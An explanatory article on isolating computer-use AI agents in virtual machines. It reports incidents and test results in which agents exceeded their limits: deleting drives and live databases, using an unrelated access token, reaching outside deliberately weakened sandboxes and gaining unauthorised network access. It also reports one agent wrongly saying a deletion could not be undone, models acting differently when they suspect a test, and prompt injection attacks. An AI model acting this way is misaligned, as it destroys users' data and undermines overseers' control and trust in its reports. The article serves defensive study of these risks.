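# Running computer-use AI agents in virtual machines to limit irreversible damage

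## Computer-use agents, virtual machines and irreversible actions

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer much as a person does. It receives pictures of the screen, clicks and types, and often runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). People use these agents to browse the web, manage files, write programs and work in desktop software. An agent can also delete the wrong folder or email the wrong person, and some of these mistakes are irreversible. One common precaution is to give the agent a virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer that runs on a physical one and has its own operating system. The operator (whoever runs the agent) can then discard the VM if something goes wrong.

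How much a virtual machine (VM) helps depends on where an agent's actions take effect. The operator can use a VM to keep most mistakes away from the physical computer and to undo most of what happens inside the VM. It is almost no help with an email the agent has already sent.

### The agent loop

The model acts on the machine only through an ordinary program. It produces text, some of which is a request in a fixed format to click, type or take a screenshot. The program carries out the request and sends the result back to the model, which then makes its next request. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, calls this cycle the "agent loop". Anthropic's version gives the model 17 tools, including `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type` and `zoom`.

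Suppose a user asks the agent to open a file called notes.txt on the desktop, change a meeting date from 12 May to 14 May, and save the file. The exchange runs roughly like this:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, along with a list of the available tools.
2. The model requests a screenshot. The program takes one and returns the image.
3. The model finds the file's icon in the image and requests a double click at its coordinates, say 210 pixels across and 340 down. The program performs the click and a text editor opens.
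4. After another screenshot, the model requests several actions at once: a double click on "12" to select it, the text "14", the key combination Ctrl+S, and a final screenshot.
5. The program performs these in order and returns the results. The new date is there in the picture, so the model replies to the user in plain words and requests nothing more, which ends the loop.

The order in step 4 matters because typed characters go wherever the keyboard focus is. If the double click misses, "14" goes into another part of the file and Ctrl+S saves the error. Anthropic tells developers to run such a batch in sequence and stop at the first failure. This catches actions that return an error, but a click on the wrong spot usually doesn't return one. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result, and suggests instructing it to take and assess a screenshot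 after each step. Developers usually cap the number of rounds as well. Anthropic's sample code stops after ten by default, mainly to avoid an endless loop and its cost.

*OSWorld*, a benchmark for computer-use agents (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), formalises this cycle by modelling a task as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the computer is in a state *s*, the agent receives an observation *o* (a screenshot, for instance) and chooses an action *a*, and a transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* determines the next state. The process is partially observable because a screenshot shows only a small part of the computer's state. For example, an agent that saves notes.txt cannot see the synchronisation program that may be copying the file to a cloud drive at that moment.

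### Hosts, guests and the other terms

The host is the physical computer and the operating system that runs directly on it. The guest is the operating system inside the virtual machine and the programs that run there. A hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines, gives each one a share of the processor, memory and disk, and keeps them apart from the host and from each other. The guest's disk appears to its programs as a whole disk, but it is often a single large file on the host.

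A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Containers start faster and take up less space than VMs, but sharing the kernel makes their isolation weaker.

A snapshot is a saved state of a virtual machine's disk, and sometimes its memory, that the operator can restore later.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a webpage, an image or an email, to get the agent to follow them as if they came from its user. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will follow planted commands in some circumstances, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Harm can therefore come from outsiders as well as from the model's own mistakes, because anyone who can put text on a page the agent visits can try to control what it does.

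### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible when the operator cannot undo its effects with the means at hand. By design, this definition depends on what the operator prepared beforehand. In the example above, Ctrl+S overwrote the old meeting date. If the operator has this morning's backup, they can restore the old version in about a minute. If there is no backup and nobody remembers the date, it is lost, even though the keystroke and the bytes on the disk are the same in both cases.

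In the notation of *OSWorld*, an action takes the computer from state *s* to state *s′*. The action is reversible if the operator can get from *s′* back to *s*, or close enough to it. A snapshot is an unusually general way to do this, because the operator can use it without knowing which of the agent's actions went wrong. But the snapshot must predate the mistake, and restoring it discards the good work done since along with the bad.

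Disclosure is harder to reverse than deletion. OpenAI has an internal safety benchmark for computer use whose scenarios include deleting data, exposing confidential information and sharing a dashboard too broadly. A backup can restore deleted data. After a disclosure, the operator can limit the consequences by withdrawing access or changing a password, but people who have read the information still have it.

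An agent in a VM can affect the guest, the host and outside services. An outside service is any other system the agent can reach, such as email, a bank or a cloud database. The notes.txt example can happen in any of the three.

If the file sits on the virtual disk, the damage stays inside the guest and the operator can restore a snapshot. The same is true of much larger accidents. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a harder successor to the first benchmark, describes an agent that noticed it had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which ran the free space down to zero. That could disrupt someone's afternoon on a work laptop, but on a virtual machine with a recent snapshot, the operator only has to reset it.

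If an agent changes a file in a folder that the host shares with the guest, it changes a real file on the host, and restoring the guest doesn't undo the change. Software in the guest can reach the host's files only through openings like this one or through a hypervisor flaw that lets a program escape. A VM therefore protects the host only by preventing damage, and it can't repair any damage that does occur there.

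In the worst of the three cases, the agent emails notes.txt to twelve colleagues. Restoring a snapshot does not remove the message from their inboxes, and it may erase the guest's record of sending it. XLANG Lab and collaborators found a more serious example, in which an agent pushed a software project to GitLab, a code-hosting service, and thereby leaked an API key (a credential that lets programs use a service) that someone had left in one of the project's files. A better hypervisor would not prevent this kind of leak.

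Much of the useful work that computer-use agents do requires outside services. The first examples of computer use in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, are filling out online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. An agent in a VM with no outside connections would be very safe but could do hardly any of this.

### Where the practice comes from

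People were isolating untrusted software in virtual machines (VMs) before computer-use agents existed. The *OSWorld* paper (Xie et al., April 2024) gave an early and influential explanation for running the agents in VMs: a VM keeps the agent from doing irreversible damage to the real host machine, and snapshots make it efficient to reset the environment.

The second reason matters a lot in a benchmark. *OSWorld* has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, and each must begin from a known state so that changes left by one run don't affect the next. A program on the host reads a configuration file that names the snapshot to use, starts the virtual machine (VM), downloads files and opens applications until the desktop resembles work in progress. The agent sends its actions as Python code, which runs inside the VM. When the agent finishes, the program copies the relevant files to the host and a script checks them.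 Xie and colleagues did not rely on a separate snapshot for every task because each would have taken gigabytes.

Neither of their two reasons covers outside services. *OSWorld 2.0* addresses that gap, at least for testing, with purpose-built copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. The paper explains that live sites change their layouts, block bots and accumulate histories that nobody can reproduce. A side benefit of the copies is that a mistaken bank transfer moves no real money. An agent doing real work has no such protection, which is one reason to be careful about treating a clean benchmark run as evidence of safety in deployment.

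Anthropic's guidance to developers does reach beyond the machine. As of October 2026, it suggests that they consider four precautions:

- using a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, to prevent direct attacks on the system or accidents;
- keeping sensitive data, such as account logins, away from the model, to prevent theft of information;
- limiting internet access to an allowlist of domains (a list of permitted sites), to reduce exposure to malicious content;
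- asking a human to confirm decisions that might have meaningful real-world consequences, as well as anything that requires affirmative consent, such as accepting cookies, completing a financial transaction or agreeing to terms of service.

Only the first of these four precautions is about the VM. The other three mostly concern what the agent can reach or commit to outside it, which seems right because that is where the unrecoverable effects are. The first precaution can be met with either a VM or a container, and Anthropic's own reference implementation uses a container. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist prompt injection and also runs classifiers (smaller models that scan screenshots and other results for planted instructions). It still tells developers that the four precautions are important even when the classifiers are on.

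### How capable the agents are

When Xie and colleagues published *OSWorld*, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and human testers completed 72.36%. The models struggled to work out where to click, repeated themselves, and failed when an unexpected window appeared. Confining them was sensible, even though they could do little.

Agents have since passed the 2024 human figure. According to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, the benchmark's maintainers have corrected the task set and run submissions themselves under consistent settings, and they call the new version OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by 7 August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% working from the screen alone, and a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent led the full leaderboard at 90.2%. The corrections make the comparison with the human figure rough, but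 both scores exceed it by enough that this hardly matters.

Scores like these depend only on whether the agent reaches the right final state. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) instead graded agents step by step, on more than 300 tasks divided into over 2,800 subgoals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, against 83.4% on the ordinary benchmark. The failures included clicks in the wrong place and actions unrelated to the current subgoal. Those stray actions matter for limiting damage because an agent can break something on the way to the right final state.

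The original tasks are also short, taking a person about two minutes each. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, fully completed only 20.6% of them. Scores have risen quickly since then. In later results collected by Steel.dev, Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks and scored 77.9% with partial credit for subtasks, although Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

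Operators are now confining agents that are good enough to trust with an afternoon's work but, on the strictest measure, still fail to finish more than half of such jobs. Agents take many actions even on jobs they fail. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task in the *OSWorld 2.0* trials. Across the models whose behaviour XLANG Lab and collaborators analysed, about a quarter of all actions were terminal commands, which can each change far more than a mouse click. The agents lost track of constraints, guessed where they should have asked the user, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors or repairing them.

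Rare mistakes matter more in long tasks because each action adds risk. Suppose each action has a one in ten thousand chance of doing lasting harm, independently of the rest (an invented figure). A task of 318 actions would then have about a 3% chance of causing such harm. Over a hundred such tasks, the chance of at least one harmful action would be about 96%.

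## What damage agents have done on real and test computers

Nobody knows how often computer-use agents do lasting harm in ordinary use. People who lose files sometimes write about it, but their accounts don't show how many sessions went without harm. Researchers also run agents in VMs and count the harmful outcomes, but those counts depend on how many traps the researchers set.

Most agents in the accidents below are coding agents, which mainly type commands and seldom look at a screen. The accidents are still relevant because computer-use agents type commands too.

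### Accidents on real systems

In late 2025 a photographer from Greece was using Antigravity, Google's tool for building software with an AI agent, to make a program that would sort his pictures by rating. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that he asked the agent to clear the project's cache (its temporary files). The agent ran the deletion command on his entire D: drive. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), the command bypassed the Recycle Bin and he could not recover the files, although he had copies of most of them on another drive. He had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking, and he accepted part of the blame.

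On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox, a file-syncing service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. In *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, Cross (2026) attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

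Cross also describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The developer had told it to change only a test copy. Cross says Claude misjudged where the copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another elsewhere on the disk. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats the story as an allegation.

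Other agents have destroyed data stored outside the user's own computer. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, which also hosts the software its customers build. He had declared a code freeze, so nothing on the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version, but he wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

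Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement about the database. This seems like good general advice, because an agent's explanation after an accident is also generated text and can be wrong about what happened and what the operator can still recover.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how, on 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, the small company Crane founded. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment (a test version of the live system) when it ran into a credential mismatch. To fix this, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. That volume held the live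 database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old, because Railway kept its ordinary backups in the same volume as the data. The next day, a Saturday, people came to collect their rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) cites a post from Crane to confirm that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, the company also keeps off-site disaster backups and now gives customers 48 hours to undo any deletion.

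For three days, Crane had no way to reverse the deletion, although Railway did. The data was recovered too late to help the people who had needed a car on Saturday.

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars, began deleting messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta. She had tested it on a small "toy" inbox with an instruction to confirm before acting, then started using it on her real one. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post, in which she says she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". According to *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026), she said the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, when it condensed the earlier conversation to make room for more. On long jobs,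 an instruction that exists only in the conversation is a weak safeguard.

| Incident | What the user asked for | What the agent did | Recovery | Where the effect fell | Would a VM have contained it? (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Software development, with all changes frozen at the time | Deleted a live database | Rollback restored it | Outside service | No |
| Antigravity, late 2025 | Clear a project's cache | Wiped a D: drive | Deleted files lost, but most had copies on another drive | Local machine | Yes, if the guest held only copies of the photos |
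| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Handle an inbox, confirming before acting | Deleted messages | Ahmed does not mention any | Outside service | No |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine job in a test environment | Deleted the volume holding the live database | Railway restored the data within days | Outside service | Only if the access token was not in the guest |
| Baude, November 2026 | Renumber pages | Deleted a syllabus and a year of notes | Dropbox had earlier versions | Files kept in Dropbox | Yes, if the guest held copies and did not sync them |

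A VM would have helped most with the photographer's drive. The agent would have wiped a virtual disk, which he could have restored from a snapshot. A VM would probably have protected the 48,000 files too. Links in a test copy can lead to the original files when both are on the same disk, but links inside a guest that shares no folders with the host cannot lead to the host's files.

The PocketOS agent did its damage at a cloud host, where a VM cannot undo anything. But it needed a token, which according to Crane was in a file unrelated to the task. The agent would not have found that token in a fresh guest containing only the files for the job. A VM can therefore protect an outside service to some extent, as long as the operator is strict about what goes into the guest. A token that could not delete databases would also have prevented the damage. Restricting what goes into the guest would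 help less with the Replit agent, because it needed a database to do its work.

Four of the five people in the table ended up with most or all of their data, which may make such accidents look milder than they are. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. A more recent Tom's Hardware story, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

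### Mistakes, prompt injection and misuse

Baude's and Crane's agents caused damage by mistake, with no attacker involved. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 such cases. Cyera sells software for monitoring agents, so it has an incentive to count generously.

Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, explain why prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow, is a particular problem for agents that work from screenshots. A screenshot mixes the application's own buttons and menus with text written by strangers, and nothing in the image marks which is which. Clicks are ambiguous too, because they may land on a toolbar or on a button the attacker controls.

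Attackers also tend to seek different outcomes from those that mistakes cause. Seip and colleagues list stealing credentials or private files, sending messages, authorising payments and deleting data as typical goals. A snapshot can restore deleted data that was in the guest, but it can't undo the other actions, so a VM is probably less useful against prompt injection than against mistakes.

Someone who misuses an agent, for example by asking it to write harassing messages, wants the harm. They usually control the VM as well, and can give the agent whatever access the job needs. Isolation then protects only the owner of the physical computer, if that is someone else, such as a company that rents out agents.

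Researchers have built separate VM tests for these causes. OS-Harm, by Kuntz and colleagues, extends the *OSWorld* benchmark with tasks for misuse, prompt injection and the model's own misbehaviour. RedTeamCUA, by Liao and colleagues, focuses on prompt injection, with hostile content planted in environments that combine websites with a desktop. Seip and colleagues used tests of this kind to evaluate a defence that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. They report that no injection succeeded against it.

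Planted instructions still seem rare on the open web. Seip and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 of them, roughly one per 78,000 addresses. This rate understates the risk to an agent that reads email, because anyone who knows the address can send it a message.

### Harmful outcomes from harmless instructions

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested agents on tasks where the user asks for nothing wrong. Their benchmark, OS-BLIND, has 300 tasks that run in *OSWorld*'s Ubuntu VMs. In 159 of them, the danger is in the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing site (a fake page that collects passwords) or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, the danger comes from the task itself. For example, the user asks the agent to forward a document that turns out to contain confidential credentials to an outside recipient.

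Ding and colleagues count only concrete harm, so an agent passes if it opens a phishing page but types nothing into it. Each agent attempts each task three times. The "attack success rate" is the share of tasks in which at least one attempt ends in harm, even where there is no attacker in the usual sense. For the 50 pop-up tasks, the position of the agent's click determines the result. For the other 250, the model GPT-4o grades the outcome using written criteria for each task. Its grades agreed closely with those of human experts on the two systems the researchers checked, with weighted kappas of 0.945 and 0.864 (1 would be perfect agreement).

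| Agent | Danger in the surroundings (159 tasks) | Danger in the work itself (141 tasks) | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B, an open-source model | 96.2% | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 62.4% | 73.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.7% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
| CoAct-1, with GPT-5 planning and Claude 4.5 Sonnet operating the screen | 93.1% | 92.2% | 92.7% |

(The totals for EvoCUA-8B and Claude 4.5 Opus follow from the other two columns.)

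Claude 4.5 Sonnet clicked the trusting option in 94% of the pop-up tasks, which most people would find easy. The open-source models never refused a task, and the larger ones tended to do worse because they were better at completing the harmful action. When Ding and colleagues rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious, the success rate dropped substantially. So the models had learned to refuse malicious requests, but this training helped much less when a reasonable request led to harm.

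The CoAct-1 result is surprising because CoAct-1 uses the same Claude model as the second row. In CoAct-1, one model divides the job into subtasks and another, which sees only these small, harmless-looking pieces, carries them out. Claude 4.5 Sonnet could not work out the user's original intention even when it saw the subtasks together.

The agents also refused mostly in the first few steps and rarely stopped once they had started a task. Ding and colleagues gave the Claude agents at most 15 steps per task, whereas the long jobs in *OSWorld 2.0* took hundreds of tool calls. If the pattern holds in those jobs, an agent would usually meet a danger long after the steps where it is most likely to refuse.

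Judging roughly by the task categories, a VM could contain only part of this damage. Malware deployment, system sabotage and code injection make up 59 of the 300 tasks, and their damage would fall mainly on the guest, where restoring a snapshot could undo it. Credential phishing and data exfiltration (sending private data out) make up 89 tasks, and restoring a snapshot would not undo that harm. Many of the remaining tasks, such as fraud and harassment, harm other people rather than the computer.

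The 73% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet also counts harm in any of three attempts, so the rate per attempt could be much lower. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of ending in harm, then 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.73, which gives *p* ≈ 0.35. The average chance per attempt is higher if some tasks are more dangerous than others, and it reaches 0.73 in the extreme case where the agent falls for the same traps every time. The model therefore probably did harm in somewhere between a third and three quarters of single attempts.

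All of those attempts contained a trap, which most ordinary jobs don't. The chance of harm in an ordinary job is roughly the chance of meeting such a trap multiplied by the chance of falling for it, and OS-BLIND measures only the latter. If one ordinary job in a thousand contained a comparable trap (an invented figure), Claude 4.5 Sonnet would do harm in one job in every 1,400 to 2,900. That rate is far below 73%, but still worrying for a company that runs thousands of jobs a day.

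Success rates also depend on the choice of traps. Across the same six agents, the rates were on average 3.8 times as high on OS-BLIND as on OS-Harm, so they cannot be fixed properties of a model. They are more useful for comparing models on the same test, such as the two Claude models here. Both of those models date from 2025, and current models may have different rates.

### Reaching outside a weakened sandbox

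*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. It is meant to show what models do when their sandbox has a gap, and why. Each scenario gives the model a routine task in a sandbox that the researchers have deliberately weakened, with something outside the sandbox that would help it finish the task.

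In *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside their sandbox in 21 to 32% of test scenarios, across 26 environments that included containers and VMs. They misused what was there at a rate of 0.6 to 1.6%, far less often than earlier models.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Anthropic's results for individual models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. The two lower figures fall between Faisal's ranges, so they presumably cover more than misuse but less than every step outside the sandbox.

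The fall from 39% to about 3% is large and is good news for operators whose sandboxes have faults they don't know about. The scenarios had a gap and a reward on the other side of it, and a well-maintained VM should have neither, so the result does not mean that an agent will leave its VM in 3% of ordinary sessions. Instructions matter too. O'Rahilly and Kaviani cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96% with simple measures at deployment, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model.

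Real rates could also be higher than the tested ones, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which used tools for reading the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. These were general audits, not the sandbox tests, but the objection seems fair and applies to the sandbox results too. If Mythos 5.2 is more careful when it suspects a test, 3.1% is too low an estimate for a real sandbox with the same faults.

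### Tests that affected real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave Claude access to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in August, in a set that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

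The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test where the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is.

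Nine in 43 is about 21%, a much higher rate than one should expect from an agent doing office work. The task was to break into something, and the models in all of these tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The four accidental cases are more useful to someone setting up a VM. Everyone involved believed the test was offline, and the model was told the same in its instructions. An operator can avoid this mistake by checking, before the agent starts, what the guest can connect to.

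## Choosing where the agent runs and what separates it from the host

An operator can run a computer-use agent on the user's desktop, in a VM on the user's computer, or on a machine that someone else hosts. This choice largely determines which of the user's files and logins the agent can reach.

Suppose an employee wants an agent to turn a folder of receipts into an expense claim and submit it on the company's website. On the employee's desktop, the agent has everything it needs. The receipts are in the Downloads folder, and the browser is already signed in to the claims site. But the agent can also reach the employee's tax returns in the next folder and the bank account the browser is signed in to.

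With a local VM, the employee first spends a few minutes copying the receipts into the guest and signing in to the claims site there. The agent can't open the tax returns or the bank account, because neither is in the guest. With a hosted machine, the employee uploads the receipts to the provider's servers, and the agent can keep working after the employee closes the laptop.

The agent could submit a wrong claim from any of the three places, because it has the same login to the same site in each. Moving the agent mainly protects what the job doesn't need.

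An agent running on someone's desktop often inherits all of that person's privileges, including browser cookies, access tokens and the keys for logging in to other computers. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026), a paper on copying live desktops for agents, calls this problem "ambient authority". The paper also describes drawbacks of the alternatives. A cloud workspace leaves the user's PC intact, but the user must move data and applications to the provider. A separate PC contains the damage but costs money and lacks the user's work in progress.

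This seems too harsh for jobs like the expense claim, where copying a few receipts is easy, but it is fairer for a job that depends on a dozen open windows and a half-finished spreadsheet.

### How much of a computer a task needs

Huang and colleagues also measured how much of a computer the *OSWorld* tasks use. They recorded the files and system calls involved when an agent called Agent S3 and a human carried out the same tasks. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to read a file or open a network connection.

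The computer had more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The tasks used roughly a quarter of the system calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than the total. A factor of a hundred would mean about a thousand files per task. The human's usage was also small, so the tasks mostly explain the low usage, and it would probably be low for other agents too.

Limiting which files an agent can reach and limiting which system calls it can make protect against different dangers. Deleting a file takes only an ordinary system call, which many desktop tasks need. Cutting the allowed calls from 400 to 100 would not have saved the Greek photographer's drive, but giving the agent only the files for the job would have. Limiting system calls helps more against a program that tries to exploit a flaw in the kernel, because each call runs kernel code that might contain one.

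These were short tasks, and longer jobs would presumably use more. An operator also has to decide what to provide before the job starts, when nobody knows exactly which files the agent will open. Copying one project folder into a VM is much easier than listing a thousand permitted files on a working desktop.

### What current products isolate

Many products that advertise an isolated environment isolate only some of the agent's actions. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is one example.

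According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork sessions run in the cloud by default. The agent loop and any code Claude writes run in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic destroys the sandbox when the session ends. Claude reaches files on the user's computer through the Claude Desktop app, whose file tools open only the folders the user has connected.

Some existing users still have local sessions. On the Pro and Max plans, these are limited to tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026. In a local session, Claude's shell commands and code run in a Linux VM on the user's computer, using Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor. The agent loop and its tools for reading and writing files run directly on the host, so Claude can still edit files in the connected folders if the VM fails to start. The VM protects the host from Claude's code, while an ordinary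 permission system controls Claude's file edits.

Mouse and keyboard actions have no such protection in either kind of session. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that computer use has "no sandbox between Claude and what's on your screen". Claude clicks and types on the user's real desktop, and through the apps the user approves, it can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders. Cowork normally asks before permanently deleting a file, but this safeguard doesn't cover computer use. A user who reads that Cowork runs in an isolated environment could easily assume the clicks are isolated too.

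Anthropic relies on other precautions here. Its *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Claude tries a direct connection to a service first, then a browser, and operates the screen only when neither works. Claude asks before using each app, and Anthropic blocks some sensitive ones by default, such as trading and cryptocurrency platforms. These permissions have gaps. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

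Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that a cloud session can't reach the user's computer while the desktop app is closed, so users can cut off that access by closing the app. The session keeps running, though, and Claude could still delete messages through an email connection.

OpenAI also offers both remote and local placement. Its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a separate computer in the cloud, which uses none of the open tabs, cookies or saved passwords from the user's own browser. Users sign in to websites separately, through a form that hides the password from the model. Each login remains available for future tasks until it expires. A remote browser that starts with no access to the user's accounts can therefore gain a good deal of access over time, unless the user clears the saved sessions from time to time.

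OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* directs people to the desktop app for work on their own files, because tasks on the web and mobile versions run in the cloud and cannot directly open files on the computer. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* tells users to keep the "Work locally" setting selected when a task needs the computer's apps or files.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also operate desktop apps. OpenAI introduced this on macOS in April 2026, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Computer Use to Codex App on Windows* reported that it later came to Windows 11. OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that Codex's shell commands and file edits follow the user's sandbox settings, but its actions in apps can affect things outside the project. OpenAI does not let Codex operate terminal apps (windows for typing commands) or the Codex app itself, since that could bypass its security policies. Codex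 also can't approve administrator prompts.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use sandboxes for code and app permissions for clicks on the real desktop. This makes sense because people often turn to computer use when they need an app that exists only on their own machine. But a user who wants the clicks confined too has to set up a VM and run the agent inside it.

Microsoft is previewing an option between the user's real desktop and a VM. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the agent workspace, which gives an agent its own account and its own Windows session with a separate desktop. Microsoft considers this more efficient than a full VM for common operations. The agent can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Recent preview builds ask the user for consent by default. For most people, those folders contain nearly everything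 they would mind losing, so the workspace offers little protection against a mistaken deletion once the user has agreed. Microsoft also rents out hosted Windows computers for agents, called Windows 365 for Agents, and charges by use.

| Product | Where code runs | Where clicks and typing take effect | User's files within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, cloud session | Temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers | User's real desktop | Connected folders, plus whatever approved apps can open |
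| Claude Cowork, local session | Linux VM on the user's computer | User's real desktop | Connected folders, plus whatever approved apps can open |
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Remote computer | Browser on that computer | None directly, but the agent can use accounts the user signs in to there |
| Codex with computer use | User's computer, under sandbox settings | User's real desktop | Project files, plus whatever approved apps can open |
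| Windows agent workspace (preview) | Separate account on the user's computer | The agent's own Windows session | Six personal folders, with consent |

Developers who build their own agents have more control, because they supply the computer. In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends an isolated browser or VM and an allow list of sites and actions. It also lists companies that rent out ready-made browsers and desktops. Google's *Computer use* tells developers to use a sandboxed VM or container, and supplies a Docker container. Google also hosts sandboxes, which Google Cloud's *Computer Use* describes as containers with a web browser inside. Cua, an open-source project, provides tools for running agents in local VMs as well as containers and hosted sandboxes.

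### Comparing the ways to isolate an agent

Google's advice treats VMs and containers as alternatives, but they isolate an agent in different ways. In *Coding Agents in KVM*, Nagashima (2026) compared the main options on Linux before building KVM-Agent, an open-source tool that sets up VMs for coding agents. The table below follows that comparison and adds a row for microVMs, which are VMs with few virtual devices.

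| Option | What separates the agent from the user's system | What the agent can do inside | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate computer | Different hardware | Anything, including administration | Takes up a whole machine, and recovery must come from outside it |
| Separate user account | File permissions | Whatever the account allows | Shares the kernel, and exposes any file the account can read |
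| Container | Kernel features that restrict groups of processes | Depends on the settings | Shares the kernel, and careless settings can expose the host |
| MicroVM | A hypervisor, a separate kernel and few virtual devices | Anything in the guest | Poorly suited to full desktops |
| Full VM | A hypervisor, a separate kernel and a full set of virtual hardware | Anything in the guest | Uses more memory, needs maintenance, and has more virtual devices to attack |

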